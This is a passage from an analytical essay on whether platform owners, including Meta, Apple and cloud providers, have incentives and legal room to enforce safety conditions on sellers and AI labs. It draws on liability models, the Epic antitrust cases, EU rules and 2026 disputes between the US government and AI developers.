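Meta even capped M. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. According to Fortune (2025), when staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, Meta wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

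Meta's crackdown in China shows that it could reduce banned ads when it tried. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% of Meta's Chinese revenue to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view, the 0.15% was not a hard limit, and the China team was always meant to be temporary. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Some of this is fair, since leaked documents include managers' proposals as well as the company's actions. But the Chinese figures are actual results, and they got worse when the effort stopped.

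A platform owner can also reduce s without reducing the harm. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Meta feared Japan would make it verify every advertiser, which would probably reduce fraud but cost revenue. Meta responded with a burst of enforcement and worked to make scam ads "not findable". Hiding a problem may cost a platform less than fixing it if regulators judge the platform by what they can find on it.

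### Hua and Spier's model

The obvious remedy is to raise s by making the platform pay for harm. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyzes when this helps. In its model, a platform connects users with two types of seller, safe and harmful. Each seller knows its own type, but the platform doesn't. Harmful sellers gain more from each transaction than safe ones, but the harm they cause exceeds their gain.

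The platform chooses the price it charges every seller per transaction and how much effort, e, to put into finding harmful sellers. It finds and blocks a fraction e of them, and the cost rises ever more steeply as e approaches 100%.

In one example that fits the model's assumptions, a safe seller gains $8 per transaction and has a 2% chance of causing $100 of harm, so it adds $6 to society on average. A harmful seller gains $10 and has a 20% chance of causing the same harm, so it costs society $10 on average. One seller in ten is harmful.

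Suppose the sellers have no money to compensate victims. Safe sellers will pay up to $8 to join the platform and harmful ones up to $10, so any price high enough to deter the harmful sellers would also drive out the safe ones. The platform charges $8. If it doesn't have to compensate victims either, it earns $8 from each seller, safe or harmful, so it spends nothing on telling them apart.

Now suppose the platform has to pay victims part of each $100. A harmful seller brings in $8 but has a 20% chance of triggering a payment, so once the payment exceeds $40, the platform loses money on that seller and pays for checks. If the payment is $90, each harmful seller costs the platform $10 (0.2 × 90 − 8), the same as it costs society, and the platform does the right amount of checking. At the full $100, the platform loses $12 per harmful seller and checks too much, because it ignores the $2 that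 the seller was making.

The general formula for the best payment in this case is

w(platform) = d − w(seller) − (1 − θ(safe) ÷ θ(harmful)) × (ŵ − w(seller))

where ŵ = (α(harmful) − α(safe)) ÷ (θ(harmful) − θ(safe))

Here d is the harm, w is what each party pays the victim, θ is a seller's chance of causing harm, and α is the seller's gain. In the example, ŵ is about $11, the value of w at which both types of seller would be willing to pay the platform the same amount.

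If the law can make sellers pay more than ŵ, harmful sellers become less willing than others to pay the platform's price, so the platform can deter them by raising it. In the example, the platform does this even when it isn't liable itself, as long as sellers owe about $15 or more. If they owe between $11 and $15, the platform prefers a lower price that keeps all sellers, unless it is liable too.

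AI looks like the case in which sellers can't pay for the harm they cause. A young lab could not compensate the victims of a $10 billion accident, and even the richest lab could not cover the worst accidents people fear. A lab that skips safety tests also saves money and releases its models sooner, so it can pay a cloud provider at least as much as a careful lab can. Under these conditions, the economic model predicts that a cloud provider without liability won't check whether labs are safe.

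The exact numbers don't carry over to AI, since labs don't come in two fixed types. Hua and Spier argue that liability can help even when checks are useless, because the platform will raise its price instead. But that works only if the higher price drives out harmful sellers before harmless ones.

In another version of the model, users choose whether to buy. If they can see how well the platform checks its sellers and would suffer all the harm themselves, they pay less for goods from a careless platform. Even without liability, the platform then has enough reason to check its sellers, and liability may make it check too much. Liability helps again if some harm falls on bystanders or users can't see the checks. A cloud provider's business customers will therefore push it much harder to prevent data leaks than to prevent attacks on strangers.

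American law hasn't settled how much platforms should pay when their users cause harm. A federal statute, Section 230, protects them from liability for much of what their users post, but in 2021 a California court held Amazon strictly liable for a defective hoverboard that an outside seller had shipped. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that economics no longer justifies a broad shield, partly because platforms can now monitor users automatically.

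Other economists are less sure that liability makes products safer. Hua and Spier describe a model by Yasui in which buyers who expect compensation from the platform care less about a seller's reputation, so sellers have less reason to build a good one.

### Inaccurate checks

When a platform wrongly blocks a safe seller, it loses that seller's fees, so the risk of such mistakes gives it less reason to check sellers. Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be without these mistakes.

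*Audited Auctions* (2026) studies platforms that audit advertisers and penalise harmful ones. In one of its examples, the penalty has to be 20 times what the ad is worth to the harmful advertiser, and higher still if audits become rarer or less accurate. Poor audits can also drive out useful advertisers, who may have less to spend, before harmful ones. Similarly, a safety condition that requires expensive paperwork could drive out a careful university lab but not a rich, careless company.

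The platform's motives also depend on who collects the penalty. Hua and Spier exclude the option of charging detected harmful sellers more, because it would give the platform a reason to keep them. Meta did something similar to what they exclude. It banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged those it suspected with less certainty more to win ad auctions. It sold fewer scam ads but earned more on each one. Stone said tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue overall, so the policy may well have helped. Still, a cloud that charged careless labs a higher resale share would earn extra from the labs it was supposed to discipline.

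### Two clouds and one rule

Competition can make enforcement unprofitable even when every cloud would benefit from it. Suppose two clouds, A and B, each make $100 million a year selling AI models. A serious accident would hurt both, whichever one sold the model, because customers would become wary and governments would react. With no safety rule, each expects to lose $40 million a year from such accidents.

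If both clouds adopt a rule, each spends $10 million on checks and its expected accident losses fall to $10 million, leaving each with $80 million in profit. If only one keeps the rule, labs that dislike it take $30 million of profit to the other cloud, and each cloud expects accident losses of $30 million. The table gives the yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps the rule | B drops the rule |
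|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | A: 80, B: 80 | A: 30, B: 100 |
| **A drops the rule** | A: 100, B: 30 | A: 60, B: 60 |

Both clouds would rather have a common rule than none, since each gets 80 with it and 60 without it. But A does better by dropping the rule whether B keeps it (100 instead of 80) or drops it (60 instead of 30), and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop the rule and end up with 60.

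The result depends on how easily labs can switch clouds. If labs that switched took only $5 million of profit with them, a cloud that was the only one to drop the rule would make $75 million, less than the $80 million it made by keeping it. Each cloud would then keep the rule as long as it expected the other to.

Repeated competition can also help keep both clouds enforcing the rule. Suppose each threatens to drop the rule for good if the other does. A cloud that cheats gains $20 million in the first year and loses $20 million in every later year, so it will keep the rule if it values a dollar next year at 50 cents or more today. If the other cloud takes two years to notice, the threshold rises to about 71 cents.

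Cloud providers would be slow to notice a rival dropping a safety condition, because their contracts with labs are mostly private. They also compete for deals that last up to ten years, so a provider could drop the condition to win one huge contract and collect most of the gain before its rival could respond. A third provider that never accepted the condition could take customers from both.

A law that imposed an expected fine of more than $30 million a year would make keeping the rule the better choice for each cloud, whatever the other did. If the regulator caught only half of all breaches, the actual fine would have to exceed $60 million. A law would also apply to the third cloud, and the other two would avoid the risk that competition authorities object to a private agreement between rivals.

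Microsoft's recent statements are what one would expect from a company in this position. In February 2026, its president, Brad Smith, said AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety (Hersey 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By July, he was complaining of "regulation without transparent or complete rules" in Washington (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). In October, he called for global rules requiring incident reports, warnings to victims of rogue AI agents and an "emergency brake".

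Sunil (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith calls for global AI safety rules*, adds that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants the industry to standardise its methods of containing models. The industry's existing agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is voluntary and carries no penalties, so it barely changes the payoffs in the table. Microsoft may have other motives, since it can afford to comply with new rules more easily than a small cloud provider can, and it sells security products.

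### Income from usage

A platform that takes a percentage of sales earns more when people use its products more, including when they misuse them. A fraudster who uses an AI model to write scam messages pays for each request like anyone else. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) models this with a platform on which additional users increase both advertising revenue and harm.

This incentive may soon grow stronger for Apple. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Squeeze More Revenue From the App Store, Report Says* (2026) says the store earns an estimated $30 billion a year and cites a Bloomberg report that Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, and its services chief, Eddy Cue, want to raise the store's margins. Phil Schiller, who had run the store, reportedly stepped back partly because he thought making more money from it would further irritate app developers and governments, according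 to Mobilegamer.biz's *New App Store boss Eddy Cue wants to ‘squeeze additional revenue’* (2026).

If Apple earns more from each app, it loses more by rejecting one, and cutting reviewers is an obvious way to save money. 9to5Mac's *Apple might soon make App Store changes to raise revenue, increase margins* points out that it isn't clear what Apple will change, and nobody has reported a plan to relax safety checks. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, wants Apple to automate more of the work so that people can concentrate on difficult cases, which could make review better or just cheaper.

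A cloud provider with prepaid commitments loses little when a safety problem keeps a lab's model off the market for a month, because the lab owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. The provider has more to lose when the lab is deciding where to sign its next contract, or if the delay leaves the lab unable to pay.

### Shares in the customer

A cloud provider that owns part of a lab can also lose money if enforcement lowers the value of its stake. Even a small fall in Anthropic's value after a delayed release could cost Amazon more than it earns from months of reselling Anthropic's models. Amazon would also lose a great deal if a disaster ruined Anthropic, so a large shareholder has some reason to want caution. But the stake gives Amazon no financial reason to prevent harm that leaves Anthropic's value intact.

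Microsoft's investment in OpenAI seems to have weakened an unusual safety promise. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, which committed it to stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and help it instead. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the clause a top demand during Microsoft's 2019 investment, and learned as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The account rests on Amodei's notes, and he now runs a competitor, but Microsoft would have had reason to want a veto because the clause could have handed its investment to a rival.

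The conflict became public in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Board members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols. Nadella testified in 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that the board never gave him a clear explanation. According to California Insider, he had Microsoft's lawyers prepare a new company for OpenAI's staff. He feared they would leave en masse, which he said would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar.

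Nadella had reason to doubt a board that wouldn't explain why it had fired Altman. But Microsoft's stake gave it a strong interest in getting OpenAI running again quickly, whether or not the safety complaints were justified, and Altman returned as CEO within days.

### Strict with rivals, lenient at home

Many platform owners also make products that compete with the ones they judge. Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on a rival's model through a cloud that keeps 16%, or $160,000. If the cloud removes the rival and the business switches to the cloud's own model, the cloud receives the whole $1 million, less the cost of running the model. M can then be negative, which means the cloud profits from refusing the rival even if the safety complaint is weak. If the cloud delays its own model instead, it loses the full margin.

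The best-documented example of a platform's leniency toward its own products comes from Microsoft. In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release or later use in products. Microsoft has cited the board's review of GPT-4 as an example of this process.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from its joint board with OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test. Altman also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports the New Yorker's later account that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went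 ahead.

Microsoft first denied the story and later confirmed it. In 2023, it had told Semafor that a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020 used "earlier models". That may have been true of those tests, but Microsoft did not mention the test the story was about.

Warren reports in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* that OpenAI also urged Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly, because the chatbot might give false or strange answers. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in early 2023, and it soon gave such answers.

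No one seems to have reported serious harm from the Indian test. But Microsoft had helped write the rule, was competing with Google in search, and apparently faced no penalty for ignoring the board. A board that can't penalize its own members adds almost nothing to s.

Microsoft's newer promises have a similar weakness. In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for the models it builds itself, intended to keep people in control of them from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code may be good, but Microsoft will face the same temptation it faced in India if it alone judges whether its models comply.

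### Why platforms sometimes enforce anyway

Platform owners have commercial reasons to stop misconduct even when they are not legally liable for it, and *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) starts from these incentives. Reputation is the most familiar. Meta says that neither its users nor honest advertisers want scams, and a scandal over one AI model could drive away a cloud provider's customers who never used that model.

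Business customers can ask for more assurance than the public can. A bank that builds on an AI model has its own regulators and may refuse to buy without test results, security certificates or a promise of compensation. When Microsoft launched Grok 4 on Azure, it told customers that trust was "foundational". This was marketing, but it suggests Microsoft thought buyers wanted that assurance.

Insurance could give a cloud provider a financial reason to consider some of the harm to outsiders. If the provider were insured against lawsuits over the models it sold, its insurer could charge less for good checks or refuse to cover untested models. The insurer would also see claims from many companies, so it might learn which checks worked. But it would charge only for losses it might have to pay, so the premium wouldn't reflect harm for which the provider wasn't legally liable.

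Platforms have sometimes given up money. Microsoft delayed Grok 4 after bad test results, and it cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit. Meta accepted lower Chinese advertising revenue for several months. The Grok delay is especially useful evidence because Microsoft could have sold the model immediately.

These losses were small, and some were temporary. Microsoft went on to sell Grok 4, and in its listing for a later version, Grok 4.20, it again warns that the model is "less safe" than others it evaluates and sells directly (Microsoft). No cloud provider is known to have refused a customer that supplied a tenth of its revenue, roughly the share Microsoft gets from OpenAI.

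## May a dominant platform lawfully make safety a condition of access?

American competition law would usually let a cloud provider turn away a big customer over safety. Under the Colgate doctrine, from a 1919 Supreme Court case, a company may announce its conditions in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't meet them. The main exceptions are when a company uses its conditions to gain or keep a monopoly, and when competitors agree on conditions together.

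Epic's lawsuits over app stores are the best evidence of how judges treat safety as a reason for conditions on access. In 2021, a judge accepted Apple's security argument, but in 2025 the same judge rejected a version of it.

### Why Apple could keep its store closed

Epic sued Apple in 2020, after Apple removed Fortnite from the App Store. Epic claimed that Apple broke federal antitrust law by making app developers use Apple's store and payment system. It also claimed that Apple broke California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay.

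American courts judge most restrictions of this kind under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the restriction harms competition. The defendant can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by improving a product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a substantially less restrictive rule would have brought the same benefit. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

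After a trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal claims in 2021. She accepted that Apple's control over apps, including human review, made the iPhone more secure and helped it compete with Android phones. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed. It reasoned that many customers want security and privacy, and that a closed store lets Apple offer them something different from Android. Epic had proposed that Apple check iPhone apps the way it checks Mac software, which people can get from anywhere. The court held that Epic had not proved this would work almost as well without costing much more.

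The court accepted Apple's security argument because security made the iPhone a better product for the people who bought it. A cloud provider could make the same argument for a condition that protects its own customers, such as tests for data leaks. It would have more trouble defending a condition meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, since most of the people that condition protects will never be customers. The provider could reply that businesses prefer to buy from a marketplace with a good safety record, but it would need evidence.

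The ruling also depended on what Epic had proved. In a later opinion, the Ninth Circuit described Epic's antitrust claims as suffering from "a proof deficiency, rather than a categorical legal bar". A plaintiff with better evidence could win against another closed platform.

### The 27% fee

Epic won on one point in 2021. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had kept customers from making an informed choice by barring developers from telling them about other ways to pay, which was unfair under California law. She ordered Apple to let developers add buttons and links to outside payment pages. A company can therefore break California law without being a monopolist, which matters to the many cloud companies that do business there.

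When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple began allowing links and charged 27% on anything a customer bought within seven days of tapping one. That rate was its usual 30% minus three points for the cost of processing payments. But in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's opinion on the dispute that followed, Judge Milan Smith wrote that Apple knew processing would cost app developers more than 3%.

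The table shows the effect on a $10 purchase, assuming the app developer pays a card processor 2.9% plus 30 cents, a common American rate. The developer would keep $7.00 through Apple's own payment system. The last column shows how many buyers the developer could lose on the way to its website and still make more than it would through Apple.

| Apple's commission on a linked purchase | App developer keeps | Buyers it could afford to lose |
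|---|---|---|
| 27% (January 2024) | $6.71 | None |
| 15% (Apple's 2026 proposal) | $7.91 | 11.5% |
| 0% (since April 2025) | $9.41 | 25.6% |

Apple had also studied the loss of buyers, which it called "breakage", and calculated how much would make links unprofitable. It then made links harder to use. They could appear only once in an app, and never on a page where the customer could buy through Apple. The "button" had to match its background, which made it invisible. Customers who tapped a link saw a full-screen warning that Apple's staff had discussed making "scarier". In it, Apple disclaimed any responsibility for keeping web purchases private or secure.

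Apple told the court that these rules protected users. Gonzalez Rogers found that this was a pretext, and the appeals court saw no clear error in her finding. Apple said that links that log customers in automatically were a privacy risk, but it let developers use them for other purposes. It also required no warning when an app sent customers elsewhere to pay for physical goods. One of Apple's witnesses could think of no reason for the invisible button except to stifle competition.

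In April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, banned it from charging any commission on purchases made through links to outside websites, and referred the company and one of its executives for criminal investigation.

Apple's security argument failed in large part because its own documents showed staff discussing revenue where the company had told the court about security. A cloud provider should expect a court to read its internal messages in the same way. If it required a month of outside testing for a rival's model but none for its own, its safety argument would probably fail too. A provider that applied the same published test to every model, including its own, would have a much better defence.

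### Can a platform charge for keeping people safe?

In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but decided that a permanent ban on every commission went too far. The court recommended that Apple be able to recover the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for handling outside links, and some compensation for technology used directly in purchases made through them. It also recommended that Apple "receive no commission for the security and privacy features it offers to external links".

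The opinion doesn't explain this last exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage suggesting that Gonzalez Rogers could have let Apple charge a reasonable fee based on its actual costs of protecting users. Apple's *Reply iso Application for Stay of District Court Proceedings* (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit offered the whole cost test only as a possible course of action. Apple is right about the wording, but the district court has treated the test as instructions.

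In August 2026, Apple proposed commissions on purchases made outside the App Store of 15% for standard apps, 10% for subscription renewals and members of some of its programmes, and 5% for small sellers. 9to5Mac's *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases* quotes Apple's argument that the app developers who bring in most of the store's revenue could profitably link to outside purchases at these rates. Apple justified the rates by citing the value of its technology and noted that Epic had accepted a standard rate of 20% for links from Google Play. Epic replied that the proposed fees were "far outside of the bounds" of what the Ninth Circuit allowed, 9to5Mac reported. Apple also asked the judge to order a settlement conference.

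Apple can't charge anything on linked purchases in the United States until the court approves a rate, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Epic v. Apple*. Approval may take a while. In late November, AppleInsider's *Apple hands Epic less than 1% of required documents* (2026) reported that Epic had complained about the evidence it received and that the court also had concerns.

The US Supreme Court has agreed to review the contempt finding and will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to its docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). A ruling is expected by June, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. The dispute is partly about whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that it has arguably obeyed to the letter. The federal government's brief supports neither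 side but agrees with Apple on that question, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). Levytam's *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (2026) reports that thirty-two states, Spotify and Microsoft back Epic.

The justices agreed to hear only the contempt question, so Apple could win this appeal without any change to the law on whether security can justify a closed store.

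The fee ruling doesn't bind cloud companies, since it is a remedy for one company's disobedience, but it is a reason to be cautious about funding safety checks with a percentage of sales. Testing a model costs about the same whether the model earns $1 million or $1 billion, so a percentage soon brings in far more than the tests cost, and a judge may then suspect that the safety condition is meant to make money. A flat fee that covered the evaluator's bill would be easier to defend. A discount for labs that pass, like the one in the draft contract above, should be even easier to defend if the normal rate stays the same.

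### Google's order

Google lost outright to Epic in 2023, when a jury found that it had built an illegal monopoly on Android. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google* explains why Apple's earlier win against Epic didn't help Google. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, while Google licenses Android to other phone makers. Epic's evidence included Google's agreements with those companies.

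The court's order of October 2024 requires Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play. Google may screen those stores and their apps for safety, but if someone challenges the screening, Google must prove that it is strictly necessary. Google may charge a reasonable fee for screening, based on its actual costs, and a technical committee helps to settle disputes. This is the most useful American app-store ruling for a cloud provider that wants to check AI developers, because it assigns the burden of proof and establishes how the checker is paid.

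*Brief of Amici Curiae Computer Security Experts* (Mitchell, 2025) warned the Supreme Court that the order would expose more than 100 million Android users to malicious links and lead to an explosion of scam app stores. Only one rival store was available inside Google Play by early November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the experts were right.

Epic and Google later settled, and asked the court to replace the order with milder terms. They dropped the request in July 2026, when it became clear the court was unlikely to agree, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026). The fee cuts in the settlement went ahead anyway, because most of the terms in the term sheet signed by Epic Games and Google (2026) don't depend on the court's approval.

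Apple's security argument has also failed in Australia. In August 2025, federal judge Jonathan Beach found that Apple's tight control over apps and payments was anticompetitive. *Why App Store security is no longer Apple's silver bullet* (Sinha, 2025) says Apple's security defence "fell flat". In October 2026, the court ordered Apple to allow rival stores, direct downloads and other payment services for Australian users from 1 March 2027.

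### Europe's test of necessity

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms the European Commission has designated. Under one of these duties, Apple must allow other app stores and direct downloads on the iPhone. Apple may still take measures to stop outside apps from endangering the phone or its operating system, if the measures are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and Apple justifies them.

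A measure is strictly necessary only if nothing less restrictive would protect the phone, and Apple has to prove this. In the American case, Epic had to prove that a less restrictive system would work, and it failed. The system Epic proposed was close to the notarization that Apple now runs in the EU, where Apple checks every app but lets people get apps outside its own store. The burden of proof can therefore decide whether a closed store is lawful.

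The test also limits what Apple may check for, since a ban on pornography doesn't protect the phone the way a malware scan clearly does. When an independent store in the EU began offering a pornography app for the iPhone in February 2025, Apple said it was deeply concerned about the risk to children but that the DMA left it no choice.

A similar rule for AI could allow a platform to refuse a model that might attack its servers, but not one that might help customers attack someone else's. Most of the severe dangers in AI developers' safety frameworks are dangers to third parties. If legislators wanted platforms to act on them, the law would have to name them as legitimate reasons to refuse access, as the DMA names the integrity of the device.

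The Commission has also used the DMA against Apple's fees and entry conditions. In April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could send customers to cheaper offers. It also took the preliminary view that Apple's fee per installation and strict eligibility rules discouraged developers from using other stores. Apple's terms of October 2026, with the lower commissions described earlier, resulted from that dispute. Apple said the changes resolve its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution (Stanciuc, 2026, *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight*). The new terms left notarization in place.

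### Do the clouds have that much power?

Most of these rules apply only to companies with great market power, and no cloud company has as much as Apple has over the iPhone. Synergy Research Group, a market analyst, estimates that Amazon held roughly 30% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, Microsoft about 20% and Google about 13%. American courts seldom find that a company with less than half of a market has a monopoly. Judge Gonzalez Rogers didn't find that Apple had one, even though she put its share of mobile game transactions slightly above half.

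Market share may understate a provider's power over a particular customer. The mid-sized lab in the earlier example, which uses only one cloud, has few alternatives while chips are scarce, even if its provider has only 20% of the world market. But dominance in competition law means power over the market as a whole, and the law rarely protects a customer just because it has become dependent on its supplier.

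Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), took a stricter view of the market. In July 2025, after an inquiry of nearly two years, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that both had significant market power. Fewer than 1% of customers switched each year. The CMA blamed "egress fees", which customers pay to move their data out, and technical differences between clouds. It also found that the way Microsoft licensed its software for use on rival clouds harmed those rivals. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider investigating both companies for "strategic market status", a designation that would let it write rules for their conduct.

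In November 2025, the European Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeepers under the DMA, aiming to finish in about 12 months. Neither cloud met the act's usual thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU, a measure that suits social networks better than data centres. The Commission can still designate a service that misses them if it is an important and entrenched gateway between businesses and their customers. It also opened a third inquiry into whether the act's duties suit cloud computing.

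Designation wouldn't forbid a cloud provider from setting safety conditions. The duty to admit rivals' apps applies to operating systems, and the duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not clouds. A rule against disproportionate conditions for ending a service would apply. A cloud provider might break that rule by cutting off a lab for filing a test report one day late, but probably wouldn't by cutting off a lab that lied about a serious danger.

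Rules that make it easier to switch clouds could matter more. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a customer can generally leave its cloud provider with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must then help it move, normally within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch, including egress fees. They can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed contract early, so leaving could be expensive for a lab that has committed to spending billions.

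These rules make it easier for a lab to leave a cloud, so they weaken any safety condition that a single cloud imposes. This is a drawback of good competition policy, though the effect is probably small for the leading labs, which already use several clouds. Easier switching may also help safety a little, because a careful lab could leave a cloud that kept changing its conditions for commercial reasons.

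### When rivals agree on a rule

The simplest way to keep customers from avoiding a safety condition by switching clouds would be for the big clouds to adopt the same condition. In the earlier example of two clouds, both earned more with a common rule than without one. But an agreement between competitors not to deal with someone is legally far riskier than the same refusal by one company. Lawyers call such an agreement a concerted refusal to deal or a group boycott.

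The Supreme Court dealt with a similar scheme in 1961, in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas*. A gas industry association tested burners for safety and gave approved ones its seal. Radiant Burners' ceramic burner failed to get the seal, and gas companies in the association refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. The company claimed that its burner was as safe as the approved ones and that the tests were not objective because its competitors had influenced them. The Court held that if this was true, the refusal was illegal, even if one small manufacturer mattered little to the market.

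Cloud providers would face a similar risk if they jointly tested AI models and refused computing power to those that failed, as happened with gas and burners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all make models or own shares in companies that do. A start-up that failed their test could say that its competitors had designed the test and then cut off its computing power.

Courts have become more lenient since 1961 and now condemn a boycott automatically only in certain cases, typically when the companies involved have market power or control something rivals need to compete. In other cases, they apply the rule of reason. The three cloud companies would still risk automatic condemnation, because together they have about 63% of the world market.

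They also couldn't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true. It held that defendants under the rule of reason must show a benefit to competition, and can't argue that competition itself is dangerous.

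A plaintiff that wins a US antitrust case receives three times its losses, so a lab that lost $200 million because of an illegal boycott could claim $600 million. It could collect the whole sum from any one of the cloud providers involved, which would have no right to make the others contribute.

The most obvious way to lower the risk is to separate writing the standard from enforcing it. An open body could write the tests, and each cloud could decide alone whether to require them and what to do when a lab fails. The card networks work somewhat like this, with a shared security standard and separate penalties. EU guidelines favour a standard if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A promise by all the clouds to refuse any lab that fails would not meet the condition that compliance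 be voluntary.

The AI testing body has to be independent. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a volunteer on the society's boiler safety committee worked for a company that dominated the market for a safety device. He helped prepare an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying that device. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from large damages, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part. The testing body would be wise to keep employees of cloud providers and AI labs out of decisions about individual models.

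A law requiring every cloud provider to refuse untested models is the safest route, because it involves no agreement among the providers. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' access to chips already works this way. Without a new statute, the US government can sponsor voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. It used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Cloud providers could coordinate on safety tests this way only if the government sponsored an agreement.

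### When the government controls access

In 2026, the US government twice used control over access against an AI developer, and the two cases point in opposite directions.

In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Both models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

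The government used the same power an app store uses when it removes an app and later restores it, but without published rules like an app store's. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Other labs therefore have little idea how to avoid the same treatment.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a safety condition. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

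Here the customer controlled access and used that control to punish a supplier for asking for a safety term. Other AI developers could reasonably conclude that asking for such terms may lose them government business. A cloud company has even more reason to be careful, because it may sell the government far more than AI models.

But the government has a serious argument. It holds that the military should be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that elected officials, rather than a contractor, should decide what is lawful. It also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. An army can't easily rely on a system that its maker could restrict during an operation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court accepted this argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one.

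This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. A company that can stop a model from running can enforce a safety condition, and the court treated nearly the same ability as a danger. Any cloud provider that reserved the right to suspend a model on safety grounds would have similar power over its government customers.

But the argument is a better reason to buy from another company than to impose the designation. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have declined them, as any customer can. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling against Anthropic still stood in mid-November,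 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
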